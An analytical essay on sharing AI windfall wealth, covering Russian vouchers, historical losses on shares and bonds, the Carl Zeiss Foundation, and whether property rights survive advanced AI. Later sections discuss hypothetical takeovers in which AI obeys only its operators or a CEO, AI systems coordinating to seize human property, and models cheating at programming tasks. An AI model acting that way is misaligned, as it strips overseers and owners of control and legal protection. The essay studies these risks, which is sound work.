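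Vouchers traded for roughly $5 to $20. Even at $20, all of them together were worth less than $3 billion. Many people sold because high inflation was destroying their savings and they couldn't tell which companies were worth owning. More than 600 investment funds collected about a third of the vouchers, and many of those funds later failed or disappeared.

The vouchers also bought less of Russian industry than their wide distribution suggests. At about three-quarters of the companies, staff chose terms that let them buy 51% of the shares cheaply. Managers and workers together came to own about two-thirds of the average company, and managers then bought shares from workers, whose wages were often late. The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky estimated that by 2003, 22 owners controlled about 40% of Russian industry.

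Vouchers were only partly to blame for this, because even a perfect voucher scheme would not have given the public the shares that the state had kept. The government sold some of the most valuable of those shares in rigged auctions in 1995, when a bank acquired 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. By 2003 the stock market valued Yukos at more than $30 billion.

If AI shares went directly to individuals, the people who lost their jobs first would probably be the first to sell, although the scheme would exist largely to help them. One remedy is to ban sales for some years. Axios mentions Trump accounts, investment accounts for American children, as a possible way to hold AI shares. Children generally can't withdraw the money before the year they turn 18, which prevents early sales, but the accounts wouldn't help a 50-year-old who lost a job. Anthropic has supported capital accounts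 for everyone, with priority for people in jobs exposed to AI.

Locked shares help someone who is out of work only if they pay dividends, and a growing AI developer may pay none for years. A fund could provide income by selling a few shares each year, while still preventing its members from selling the rest. This avoids Russia's problem of people selling their shares, but someone has to decide how much to pay out, as in Alaska.

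### Owning part of every developer

Whoever holds shares in a single developer may have picked the wrong one. A trust can reduce that risk by exchanging its stake for smaller stakes in several developers, but it then owns less of the winner. A fund that receives 5% of every developer, as Altman proposes, gets 5% of whichever one wins. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 20% chance of reaching $10 trillion while the other four become worthless. The fund's stake would be worth $500 billion whichever developer won.

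| Developers that give 5% | Chance of owning part of the winner | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | $100 billion |
| Four, while the fifth refuses to join | 80% | $400 billion |
| All five | 100% | $500 billion |

The developer with the best prospects has the most to lose by joining the fund. If the only developer that refuses has a 60% chance of winning rather than a 20% chance, the fund's chance of owning part of the winner is 40% rather than 80%.

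A fund that owns several developers must also avoid selling shares just because they have risen, as some investors do to keep their holdings equal. Suppose a fund puts $50 into each of two companies, and one doubles in value every year while the other halves. After five years the fund has about $1,600 if it leaves the shares alone, but only $305 if it equalizes the two holdings at the end of each year. A fund can avoid this mistake by owning each company in proportion to its market value.

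The winner could also be a Chinese company or one that nobody has founded yet. Altman's proposal covers only American developers. Sanders's bill would impose its tax only once, according to Fortune (2026), so the bill might miss companies founded later. Anthropic has suggested a "digital dividend" funded by taxes on the whole AI sector. Those taxes could automatically cover new companies operating in the United States, but Congress could cut the dividend as easily as Alaska's legislators cut theirs. Shares in chip makers would partly make up for not holding a stake in the winner, since any winner will probably need a lot of chips.

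A fund that owns part of every developer is still exposed to events that hurt all of them, such as a new tax or a general loss of confidence in AI. The developers might also compete so hard that none makes a windfall. Bostrom expects that competition among several leading companies could remove a substantial part of the potential profits. The public would then benefit mainly through cheaper AI, and the fund would have little to distribute.

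## What wars and revolutions did to owners of shares and bonds

A war or revolution can damage every company in a country at once and replace the courts and registers that decide who owns them. The twentieth century had enough of these upheavals to compare how owners of shares and bonds fared. A share is ownership now, while a bond is a tradable promise by a company or government to pay interest and later return a fixed sum. This comparison is the closest historical test of the two ways of sharing AI wealth, transferring assets now and promising future windfalls.

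### Counting the markets that disappeared

Investors long judged shares by their record in the United States, which has unusually good data and had unusually high returns. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) collected price indexes for 39 countries. After inflation, US share prices rose 4.3% a year from 1921 to 1996, the highest rate of any country, while the median for the other countries was 0.8%. At those rates, $1 would have grown to about $23.50 in the United States and $1.80 in the median country. These figures exclude dividends, which *Stock Markets, Behavior, and the Limits of History* (Goetzmann, 2000) estimates added more than two percentage points a year in the United States over the previous half-century.

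Judging all markets by those that survived produces survivorship bias. Suppose ten countries have stock markets, and over fifty years shares triple in eight of them and become worthless in two. A researcher who studies only the eight will report that shares triple, but someone who had put equal sums into all ten would have only 2.4 times the original money. In *Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) model this bias by assuming that prices move at random around a trend and that a market disappears if its prices fall to a floor. The higher the floor, the more returns in surviving markets exceed what investors could have expected at the start.

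Economists disagree about how large survival bias is. Li and Xu (2002), in *Survival Bias and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, argue that it is small in the American figures, because a large bias would require long-run market survival to be extremely rare, and history doesn't suggest that it is. This is a good argument against attributing America's high returns to survival alone, but a foundation could still lose its investments if its own market disappeared.

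Researchers also have to decide what shares in a vanished market were worth. An early version of the 39-country study, described in NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), assumed that they lost half their value, and the published version assumed a loss of 75%. Bialkowski and Ronn (2014), in *Financial Markets in the Face of the Apocalypse*, argue for 100%, both after communist revolutions and in places where Nazi rule removed property rights, such as France from 1940. Total loss is the better assumption for the revolutions, because the new governments meant to keep what they took. It is too pessimistic for France, where most shareholders still owned their shares after the war, and Bialkowski and Ronn accept that their estimate is an upper bound.

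The largest dataset, in Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2024*, covers 35 markets, 23 of them from 1900. It includes dividends, adjusts for inflation and bridges temporary closures by comparing prices before and after. It treats Russian investors as having lost everything in 1917 and Chinese investors in 1949, and brings both countries back into its world index when trading resumed in the early 1990s. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's first book left out failed markets, and CFA Institute's *What Price Risk* says critics accused it of survivorship bias.

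Russia made up about 6% of the world's stock market value at the start of 1900. If it still did in 1917, the loss of its market reduced the return on a worldwide portfolio by only about 0.05 percentage points a year over 125 years. An investor with everything in Russia lost it all, which is a strong argument for a foundation to own shares in several countries.

Falling prices were a poor warning that a market would close for good. In the early version of the 39-country study, markets that never reopened fell 27% in the year before they closed, compared with 16% for markets that eventually reopened. But US shares lost 38% in 2008, when nobody's ownership was in danger. A foundation that planned to sell at the first sign of trouble would probably have sold in many ordinary crashes, and might still have owned shares when a revolution came.

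### How much owners lost

In the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, Dimson, Marsh and Staunton found that shares outperformed bonds in all 21 countries with unbroken records. Shares and bonds both became worthless in Russia and China, the two countries with broken records, so the comparison partly depends on which markets survived. The table's after-inflation losses come from the 2024 yearbook and from Credit Suisse's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2015*, by the same researchers.

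| Market and period | Loss on shares | Loss on bonds |
|---|---|---|
| World, 1914–18 | 31% | 45% |
| Russia, 1917 | 100% | 100% for Russians, over 99% for foreigners |
| Germany, 1922–23 | Large, but far from total | Almost 100% |
| World, 1939–48 | 12% | 46% |
| Germany, 1939–48 | 88% | 91% |
| Japan, 1939–48 | 96% | 99% |
| China, 1949 | 100% | 100% |

Bonds never did better than shares in these episodes, though for different reasons. When a government refuses to pay its debts, bondholders are hurt first. Inflation reduces the real value of payments fixed in money, while a company's factories keep some of their value. When bombing destroys the factories, shareholders bear the loss until too little is left to pay the lenders. Confiscation takes the company from its shareholders and usually makes its bonds worthless too. In a forced sale, the share or bond keeps its value, but someone else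 ends up owning it.

### Russia and China

The Soviet government cancelled the tsar's debts in February 1918 and had taken over most large companies by that summer, so owning shares instead of bonds gave investors no protection. Foreign investors had a better chance than Russians of recovering something, because their governments could bargain for them.

British and French claimants waited about 70 to 80 years after the Russian revolution for a settlement, too long for most of the people who had made the loans. In the 1980s Britain paid its claimants out of Russian money that had been in London since the revolution. Under a settlement with France in the 1990s, Russia paid $400 million for old bonds and seized property. About 316,000 French holders registered claims, so they were due an average of less than $1,300 each. Both deals came when Moscow wanted to borrow abroad again. North and Weingast's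 point that kings often repaid because they expected to need new loans therefore applied even to a state that had rejected the debt on principle.

After 1949, China's communist government took private companies and refused to honour earlier government bonds. Inflation had already destroyed much of their value during the war with Japan and the civil war that followed. The available figures can't separate the losses from inflation well from those the government caused, because Credit Suisse's yearbook assumes that prices in Chinese currency stayed constant from 1940 to 1949. A few shareholders may have kept something, since some Chinese companies owned assets in Hong Kong or Taiwan.

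American owners recovered more than most. In 1979 China agreed to pay $80.5 million for property that a US commission had valued at about $197 million, or 41 cents on the dollar. The settlement included no interest for the intervening thirty years. Discounted to 1949 at 5% a year, the payment was worth less than 10 cents on the dollar. The United States had frozen a similar amount of Chinese money and released it as part of the deal. That money served as a hostage in Williamson's sense, although neither country had put it in place for that purpose.

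### Germany's two collapses

Inflation in Germany over 1922 and 1923 reached 209 billion percent, according to Credit Suisse. By the end, a million-mark bond could buy only about as much as a twentieth of a pfennig had bought at the start. German companies could keep their promises to bondholders by repaying every mark on time, in money that was worth almost nothing.

The companies still had their buildings, machines and customers, and were rid of most of their debts. Even so, the economist Costantino Bresciani-Turroni calculated that their shares were worth only about 3% of their 1913 value in gold in October 1922, before recovering to roughly a quarter by the end of 1923. A shareholder who had to sell in the worst month to pay for food lost nearly as much as a bondholder.

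The courts and parliament later restored part of what bondholders had lost. In November 1923 Germany's highest civil court ruled that a debtor could not, in good faith, pay off a mortgage with worthless paper money. A 1925 law restored mortgages to 25% of their original gold value and company bonds to 15%. Most government bonds got 2.5%, though people who had held them since before mid-1920 could eventually receive more. After the law passed, holders of company bonds were not very far behind shareholders. These promises regained some of their value because the state and its courts still existed and could change the terms.

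German foundations lost heavily because prudent trustees had put their money into government bonds and mortgages, whose value inflation was certain to destroy. A rule meant to keep charities safe had tied many of them to these assets.

German shares collapsed a second time with the Second World War. The yearbook's figures show them losing 91% in 1948 alone, more than the 88% they lost over the whole decade. This implies that shares were worth about a third more at the end of 1947 than before the war, even though many German cities were in ruins. Official prices had become a poor measure of value. Global Financial Data's *The Nazis and the Stock Markets* dates Germany's price limits from January 1943 and the end of the market's interruption to June 1948, the month of the currency reform. The losses had happened years earlier but only became visible when the market reopened.

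The reform cut most private debts to a tenth of their amount in the old currency, but shareholders kept the same percentage of their companies. German shares had earlier fallen by 88%, but from 1949 to 1959 they gained 4,373% after inflation. Someone who held them through both periods had about 5.4 times the starting value by 1959, or about 8% a year. Japanese shares had fallen by 96%, so even after gaining 1,565% in the same decade, they were worth only about two-thirds of their starting value.

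Those figures describe shares in companies that could still operate in the West. Owners of factories in the Soviet zone had no such recovery. Some foreign lenders did fairly well. In a 1953 London agreement, West Germany accepted responsibility for about half of the foreign debts under discussion, and the last payments on bonds from the 1920s and 1930s came in 2010. West Germany had reason to pay because it wanted to trade and borrow abroad, and its creditors' governments were occupying the country.

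### Owners who lost shares that kept their value

A share index tracks prices regardless of who owns the shares, so it does not record the loss when a victim is forced to hand shares to a favoured buyer. In 1938 Nazi decrees forced Jewish owners to sell their businesses, usually for far less than they were worth, and to deposit their securities with banks that restricted any sale. Bialkowski and Ronn are therefore right that an unbroken series of prices can hide a complete loss of property, even if their remedy of counting the whole market as worthless goes too far.

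Before 1945, a few families in Japan controlled large groups of companies, such as Mitsui and Mitsubishi, through holding companies. The American-led occupation believed these groups supported militarism and hindered democracy. From 1946, a government commission took over the shares owned by the holding companies and the families, and sold them to employees and the public.

The occupation exchanged the families' shares for ten-year yen government bonds that they couldn't sell. Wholesale prices rose roughly thirteenfold between 1946 and 1949, so a bond issued in 1946 had lost more than 90% of its purchasing power three years later. Inflation thus removed most of the families' wealth without the occupation having to cancel their property. A separate tax took up to 90% of the largest fortunes.

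Ordinary shareholders in Japan also lost heavily. Bombing and shipping losses destroyed about a quarter of the country's wealth, and companies lost everything they had built in Korea, Taiwan and Manchuria. In 1946 the government cancelled the compensation it owed companies for war damage and wartime orders. Shareholders bear the loss when a promise to their company is broken, so the safety of a share is limited by the safety of the promises the company relies on.

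The Tokyo exchange did not reopen until May 1949. By then individuals owned about 70% of the shares in listed companies, and those who kept their shares benefited from most of the recovery. The families had also owned shares, but they no longer held them when prices rose. If the new authorities want others to own the shares, a foundation may fare no better in an upheaval that its company survives than in one that destroys the company.

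### The Carl Zeiss Foundation

The physicist Ernst Abbe established the Carl Zeiss Foundation in Jena in 1889, and two years later gave it his holdings in the optics company Zeiss and the glassmaker Schott. The foundation came to own both companies outright. Their profits funded their growth, employee benefits and the University of Jena. Because the foundation owned factories rather than bonds, the inflation of 1923 did not ruin it.

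In 1945 American troops occupied Jena but then had to hand it over to the Soviet Union. Before leaving, they took dozens of managers and scientists west. The group began building an optical factory at Oberkochen in 1946, under the name Opton. In Jena, the Soviet authorities dismantled the Zeiss and Schott works and sent equipment and staff to the USSR. According to the Carl Zeiss Foundation, 6% of the plant remained.

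The companies had partly rebuilt when the authorities in the Soviet zone confiscated them on June 1, 1948. According to a company brochure in French, available from Pacific Rim Camera, the owners received neither a hearing nor compensation, the loss exceeded half a billion marks, and the damage to the foundation's legal existence was even worse. A foundation exists under the law of a particular place and has no shareholders who can meet elsewhere. The authorities in that place now controlled the foundation's companies.

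Opton asked the government in Stuttgart to move the foundation's registered office west, and in 1949 it agreed. Neue Justiz (1964), an East German law journal with an interest in the result, quoted an official letter from February 1949 that named both Jena and the western town of Heidenheim as the foundation's legal seat. The journal argued that western officials had no power to move a Jena foundation. This was a serious legal objection, because the change depended on a government that had never supervised the foundation before.

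The factories in the East and West worked together for a few years. According to DPMA's *In cooperation with science*, the East German government cut off contact in 1953, and the police arrested some employees in Jena as spies for continuing to cooperate. ZEISS says that its western company sued the Jena company over the trademark in February 1954, and that the case became the longest in East Germany's history. Both companies claimed to be the true Carl Zeiss, and courts in different countries reached different conclusions.

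| Country | Result |
|---|---|
| West Germany | Courts supported the western foundation, and from 1957 the Jena company sold there as Jenoptik |
| Britain | In 1966 the House of Lords let the Jena side's case proceed |
| United States | Courts gave the western foundation the trademarks |

In the British case, the authority to sue depended on diplomatic recognition. Britain didn't recognise East Germany as a state, so at first it seemed that East German officials could not authorise a lawsuit. The judges got round this by treating East Germany's government as a subordinate of the Soviet Union, which Britain did recognise. The companies settled in London in 1971. According to Jenoptik, the agreement required the Jena company to drop the Zeiss name in the United States and six western European countries.

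After German reunification, the western company took over Jena's main optical business, and the foundation again had a seat in Jena as well as Heidenheim. It still owns Zeiss and Schott. But for four decades before reunification, the western foundation could not support the university and town it had been created to help.

Legal title in Jena was worthless after 1948, and little of the equipment was left by then. The employees' knowledge made the new factories possible. West Germany recognized the foundation, which let it own them, and recognition by courts abroad protected the name that customers trusted.

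None of this would have helped the foundation if the employees had kept the new business for themselves. They had the skills to start an ordinary company, but they chose to work for the foundation again. A foundation that owns part of an AI developer couldn't count on employees to do the same. When several senior employees left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, OpenAI's nonprofit received no share of the new company.

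### Shares against bonds

Shares held their value better than bonds during inflation but did just as badly in revolutions. Most bonds promised a fixed sum of money, while the promises that AI developers might make usually depend on profits, so it doesn't follow that transferring assets now is always at least as safe as promising to pay later.

Inflation erodes the value of an ordinary bond, but it would make the invented promise from the first section more valuable. That promise pays a foundation 10% of annual profits above $100 billion, and inflation lowers the real value of that threshold. A firm earning $50 billion owes nothing. If all prices then rise tenfold and profits keep pace, the firm earns $500 billion and owes $40 billion, equivalent to $4 billion at the old prices, although its business hasn't grown. The original windfall clause would be roughly unaffected, because it compares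 profits with the size of the world economy.

The German bondholders are therefore weak evidence against promises to share profits. Russia's cancelled debts are better evidence because the government refused to pay anything, but Russian shareholders lost just as much. An asset's location often mattered more than whether it was a share or a bond. A factory in Oberkochen survived while one in Jena did not, and German bonds sold abroad eventually paid foreigners far more than most German savers got from their own government.

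Shares had another advantage that profit-sharing promises could only partly copy. A shareholder who received no dividends for ten years still owned the same fraction of the company when it recovered. Under a promise of annual payments, the recipient loses the payments for years without profit, and the promise may expire before profits return.

### Why the record gives no odds for AI

The 23 markets have been open for a combined 2,750 years or so since 1900 and have had two complete losses, which implies a chance of about 0.07% a year, or 1.4% over twenty years. But two events are too few for a reliable estimate. By the usual statistical test, the true twenty-year figure could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%, even assuming that every country faced the same risk every year.

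The Russian and Chinese revolutions were hardly independent events, because China's followed Russia's example and had Soviet help. The number of complete losses depends on which markets researchers include. Communist governments took over private companies in Poland, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Romania in the 1940s, and adding those four countries would triple the number from two to six.

Less extreme losses are more common and easier to measure. LeCompte summarises a 2020 study by Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty that used records from 39 developed countries, including periods when markets were closed. It found a 12.1% chance that an investor in shares would lose money after inflation over thirty years. That risk matters to a foundation that expects steady growth from its shares, but the figure is little help in estimating the chance that ownership rights themselves will fail.

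AI caused none of these upheavals, so even a perfect count of past revolutions would measure a different risk. A foundation that exists to share a windfall needs to know how likely a breakdown is in the futures where the windfall arrives, not in an average year. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a windfall within twenty years, and property rights collapse in 30% of the futures where it arrives. This adds only 1.2 percentage points to the overall risk of a collapse, which would be almost impossible to detect in the historical record, but the foundation would lose its shares in 30% of the futures it was keeping them for.

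## If AI undermines the enforcement of property rights

A share is an entry in a register, and it has value because other people act on it. Suppose the hypothetical developer from the first section declares a dividend of $500 billion but refuses to pay the foundation its 5%. The foundation shows a judge the register, and the judge orders the company to pay $25 billion. If the managers still refuse, the court can fine them, send them to prison, or order a bank to hand over the company's money. It rarely has to, because the managers expect the bank and the police to obey the court. A promise to share future windfalls depends on the same judges, banks and police.

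Advanced AI could take people out of each of these steps, or take away their reasons to obey.

### How enforcement could fail

An AI developer today depends on the state and on its staff. It buys electricity from the grid, keeps its money in banks and employs thousands of people who could resign or go to prison. If its AI systems did their work and ran its power stations and security, it would have much less to lose by defying a court. *On Owning Galaxies*, a widely debated forum post, asks whether a chief executive whose AI obeyed only him would step down because the board had the legal right to remove him.

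In the comments, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that such a takeover would be hard to arrange. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. A chief executive would have to rewrite it in public, or persuade the staff who train the models to follow a secret version for months without anyone alerting the government. Alexander added that OpenAI's last two or three alignment teams, which work on making models pursue the intended goals, had criticised Sam Altman, left and founded competitors.

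This is a good reason to doubt that one man could stage a coup, but it is less reassuring for a foundation with 5% of the shares. Another commenter asked whether a whole company would find it just as hard to turn its AI against everyone else. Directors, staff and large shareholders could gain by cutting out small outside shareholders.

Governments, too, have practical reasons to respect people's rights, because they need workers who pay taxes and soldiers who are willing to fight. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, warn that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress revolutions much more easily, because the army would obey even without popular support. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites extended the vote because they feared a revolution, but a government with such an army would have little reason to fear one. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks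 of AI*, explores an unlikely but very damaging outcome in which AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions. The rulers might still protect their allies' property, but they would have little reason to protect a foundation's.

AI systems could also replace the clerks, bankers and managers who carry out orders. A human treasurer told to leave the foundation off the dividend list might refuse or call a journalist, but an AI treasurer that simply obeyed its operator would do neither. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that before governments give AI agents any official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when told not to.

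Finally, old fortunes could become a trivial share of the world's wealth even if the law still protected them. Europe's landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power. Factories and railways grew so much faster than farm rents that industrialists overtook the landowners, often peacefully. Suppose AI doubles the world's wealth 20 times, and newcomers, perhaps including AI systems, take part of the new wealth in each doubling. Existing owners split the rest in proportion to what they already own.

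| Newcomers' part of new wealth | Original owners' final share | Growth in the original owners' wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | About 1,000,000 times |
| 10% | 36% | About 376,000 times |
| 50% | 0.3% | About 3,300 times |

Even in the last row, the original owners become vastly richer, though they no longer control the economy. That would suit a foundation that wants to buy people food and medicine, if those stay cheap. But it would be a disaster for anyone who needs something scarce, such as land, whose price rises as fast as total wealth. The foundation's money would buy only 0.3% as much land as it does today.

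### Arguments that capital will matter more

Many people expect property to become more important after AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* responds to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge that makes this case. In that scenario, AI takes over all labour, including starting companies, so nobody can get rich by working. Everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, so all fortunes grow at about the same rate and the distribution of wealth freezes. Trammell and Patel expect even more inequality, with owners of capital receiving all of the world's income and the richest and most patient of them owning an ever larger share of the capital.

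Both arguments assume that people survive and that property law continues. They estimate what a holding would be worth in that case, but barely address whether the foundation would keep it. Trammell and Patel acknowledge this, and present their essay as working out the consequences of a model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, lists the argument's unstated premises, which are that humans remain the main owners of capital, make sensible decisions although AI outthinks them, and have their claims respected however large those claims grow. Mowshowitz agrees that the conclusion follows if all of this holds, but sees no path to such a world. He also quotes Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery, who found it odd that AI could become so capable and still remain under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. Astral Codex Ten raised a milder doubt, that voters who tolerate billionaires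 today might tax them heavily once the economy no longer needed the billionaires' effort.

### Why AI systems might keep property rights

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* offers a reason property law might continue. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution and take all of Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would fear being next, and people who expect to be robbed stop working and investing. AI systems that owned property would have the same fear, so they would leave human property alone even if they could easily take it.

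Assadi acknowledges that the argument fails if a single AI system becomes so powerful that it needs no trading partners. This might happen if AI improved its own software in a rapid feedback loop, which Assadi thinks has a 5–10% chance. Otherwise, Assadi expects AI systems to join the human economy gradually and come to depend on its rules. This expectation is based partly on the uneven abilities of models at the end of 2025, which could solve olympiad problems but struggled to book a flight. Those models are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

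It also fails if AI systems can coordinate well enough to rob only humans. Assadi doubts they can. Even perfectly rational parties fail to agree when they have secrets or can't commit to future actions, and AI systems can't fully inspect their own neural networks to prove what they will do.

Daniel Filan raised another objection in AXRP's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Alaskans produce useful things, he argued, but humans in this future would produce nothing, so AI systems could agree to rob only the unproductive. Assadi replied that today's productive AI systems will also become obsolete while still owning what they earned, so they won't want a rule that useless owners lose everything. This reply would fail if developers could keep old AI systems useful by upgrading them. Assadi anticipated the problem and asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, but Filan thought AI would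 be easier to improve because developers can record its training data and inspect its neurons.

Assadi's reply depends on AI systems finding it hard to separate humans from obsolete AI. But the two are easy to tell apart, and a rule that protected retired AI systems would not have to cover anyone else. *On Owning Galaxies* similarly argues that AI systems might respect one another's property without including humans in the arrangement. Mowshowitz adds that groups with a lot of wealth and little power have often lost their wealth to others who went on respecting each other's property. Assadi's best answer is that the world could divide in many ways other than humans against AI systems, for instance into rival groups in which humans and AI systems work together.

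Both sides cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas. *On Owning Galaxies* asks why the Spanish would not simply take the Aztecs' gold, and Assadi notes that the conquistadors did not seize everything their victims owned. Both can be right, and a foundation could lose nearly all its shares even if the conquerors did not seize everything.

The argument also requires a change in the law, because AI systems can't own property today. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to give them rights to hold property, make contracts and sue. Many small trades would then make peace more valuable than conflict to both sides. A single contract in which humans and AI systems agreed not to destroy each other would not work, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. A windfall promise has some of the same weakness. The sums are enormous, and the developer gets nothing from the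 foundation in return, so it would lose no future trade by refusing to pay.

### AI that obeys the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such agents would refuse to act illegally even to benefit the people they work for. An AI treasurer built this way would pay the foundation its dividend even if the managers objected.

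A law-following AI would also pay out a promised windfall. *Law-Following AI 3* points out that if AI agents are willing to break the law, commitments made before AGI about what will happen afterwards become less credible. A windfall clause is one such commitment. If law-following AI worked, a developer's promise could become more believable than any promise that relies on human managers, because nobody could bribe or frighten the AI responsible for paying.

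This requires developers to train their models to follow the law, and the models to keep following it in situations unlike any they have seen. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* objected that models still cheat at programming tasks, so they haven't absorbed the rules they've already been given. Alexander replied that no current method works fully, but that if humanity survives, somebody will have found a method that does, possibly by improving the present one.

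An AI that obeys the law could still do the foundation a lot of harm. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) discusses the gap between the letter and the spirit of the law, and warns that some actions are harmless when people take them but damaging at AI's speed and scale. For example, a developer's AI might persuade the foundation's directors to sign a legal contract that gives away its shares. An AI that refuses to break the law also might not help enforce it. OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in a reply under *On Owning Galaxies*, tells models not to act as enforcers of laws, so a model might refuse to hide a dividend without reporting the request to anyone.

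*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal system will adapt by itself to AI far more capable than people. That seems right, but developers can at least work on law-following AI, and governments can demand it, before the windfall. They have much less control over how many powerful AI systems there will be, or whether those systems will fear for their own property.

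### Who sets an AI's goals

Even a perfectly obedient AI might not obey shareholders. Engineers and executives decide what a model learns to do, and someone who owns 5% of the company has no direct way to influence them. If those engineers and executives were willing to use their AI to take control from the rest of humanity, they would have little reason to honour shareholders' claims. One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* observes that conspirators would naturally divide the proceeds equally among themselves.

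Another commenter defended the share register as a possible basis for a split, because directors are used to answering to shareholders and might think it the fairest. But even this commenter guessed that the chance of such an outcome was only 1–2%, and that more than 90% of the likely outcomes involved AI that didn't care about property rights.

The objection applies less to the OpenAI Foundation than to most shareholders, because the Foundation appoints the company's directors, who could decide what OpenAI trains its models to obey. If ownership percentages stop mattering, the power to appoint directors could protect the Foundation's beneficiaries better than its 22% of the shares. The Foundation would have to use this power early, before the executives had an AI that could help them ignore the board.

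*On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. The foundation would then lose its shares, but this would do no harm because the people it was meant to help would be well provided for. Astral Codex Ten is not optimistic about this, because it expects companies and governments to prefer an AI that listens to them. A foundation's shares are most useful in futures where property law survives and the gains go to a few people, so it should judge its plans mainly by how they would work in those futures.

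### Law intact, rewritten or ignored

The table assumes that the hypothetical developer from earlier now earns $500 billion a year and pays it all out. The foundation holds either a promise of 10% of profits above $100 billion or 50 million of the developer's one billion shares. In the last column, the foundation has sold those shares early for $20 billion and spent the money.

| Legal outcome | Promise | Shares | Money already spent |
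|---|---|---|---|
| The law stays intact | $40 billion a year | $25 billion a year | Lasting benefits, but no part of the windfall |
| The powerful rewrite the law, cancelling promises to charities and letting insiders issue themselves nine billion new shares | Nothing | $2.5 billion a year | The same |
| The powerful ignore the law | Nothing | Nothing | The same |

Shares have an advantage over windfall promises if powerful people rewrite the law, because those people own shares too. Cancelling a windfall clause hurts only the charity that would have received the money. A law that hurt all shareholders would also hurt the people who wrote it, so they would need one that hurt only outside shareholders. Company law can move in that direction without AI. Delaware's 2025 amendments, for example, made it harder for minority shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling shareholder.

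If the powerful ignore the law, shares and promises both fail, and so do the legal arrangements that earlier sections recommended. A trustee can't sue, an escrow bank can deliver only worthless shares, and the votes attached to a special class of stock have no effect. An AI might still help if its developers trained it to honour the foundation's title.

Wider share ownership might make the law more likely to stay intact. Bostrom's proposal for worldwide share ownership relies on owners defending the rules. Trammell and Patel similarly want capital to stay widely distributed so that "real power" does too. Wide ownership should help most against attempts to rewrite the law in a democracy, where a legislature that took property from 100 million shareholders would lose the next election.

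Broad share ownership would do little against people who could ignore elections. Even a hundred million shareholders would have no way to enforce their claims if nobody needed their labour and the army didn't need recruits. Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to destroy, which AI may spread widely, and that a society could share out enough of this ability to give everyone a say. They don't explain how to do this safely, and a world where millions of people could cause disasters would have a worse problem than shareholders losing their dividends.

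The size of each stake also matters. Few people would protest to protect $59 of shares, though they might for $1,470. Some ways of widening ownership also weaken the property rights they are meant to protect. One commenter on Bostrom's proposal would support it only if existing owners' stakes were heavily diluted or redistributed, which would show the new owners that governments can do the same to them. Buying shares for the public, or accepting them as gifts, avoids this problem. Wide ownership probably makes it somewhat more likely that property rights will still be enforced, provided the public gets its shares while votes and labour still give people influence.

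### Spending now or holding for the windfall

The surest way to protect money from a future collapse of property rights is to spend it beforehand on things nobody can take back, such as vaccinations or published discoveries. Private savings are less safe, because a bank balance depends on the same courts and registers as a share. But the developer can't take savings back, and a government would have to take them from millions of people at once.

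Suppose a foundation can spend $10 billion now or keep it in shares that might rise a hundredfold, to $1 trillion. Let *p* be the chance that the rise happens and the foundation still controls the shares afterwards. The expected amount is then *p* × $1 trillion, so judged by money alone, holding is better whenever *p* is above 1%.

However, a dollar spent later may do much less good than one spent today. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, so that $10 billion saves two million people. If AI later makes the same treatment almost free, $1 trillion might save hardly any more people than $10 billion would. The last two columns convert the expected amount into today's dollars based on how much good it would do.

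| Chance of keeping a hundredfold gain | Expected money | If a later dollar does a tenth as much good | If it does a fiftieth as much good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $900 billion | $90 billion | $18 billion |
| 50% | $500 billion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.2 billion |

Spending now is better wherever the figure is below $10 billion. The chance in the first column, *p*, is easy to overestimate because it is the product of two others. If a hundredfold gain has a 20% chance and the foundation has a 50% chance of keeping it, *p* is only 10%. A hundredfold gain is also hard to achieve for a company as large as OpenAI. It would raise the company's value from November's valuation to about $127 trillion, roughly the world's current annual economic output.

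The table slightly understates the value of holding, because shares usually keep some value when no windfall comes. If they are worth $5 billion in the other 80% of futures, and a dollar does as much good there as it does now, holding is worth $4 billion more in every comparison with a 20% chance of the gain. A foundation with a 10% chance of keeping the windfall and a later dollar worth a tenth as much would then do better by holding, with $14 billion compared to $10 billion.

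Trammell and Patel give another reason to be patient. In a fully automated economy, returns could be many times the 5% that American private foundations must give away each year, so foundations that spent slowly would own a growing share of the world's wealth. At a 30% return, a foundation giving away 5% of its assets each year would still grow about eightfold in a decade, compared with nearly fourteenfold if it gave nothing. It could help people throughout the transition and keep more than half of the gain, as long as the law was still enforced and it could sell shares.

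Astral Codex Ten was suspicious of early spending for a different reason. When OpenAI first announced that its nonprofit would trade away its claim on future profits, the blog's pessimistic reading was that investors would capture the windfall and buy off everyone else by "funding some hospitals". That complaint is fair when a developer offers $10 billion of hospitals in place of shares worth far more, but it is weaker when a foundation already owns the shares and decides that hospitals are the better use of some of them.

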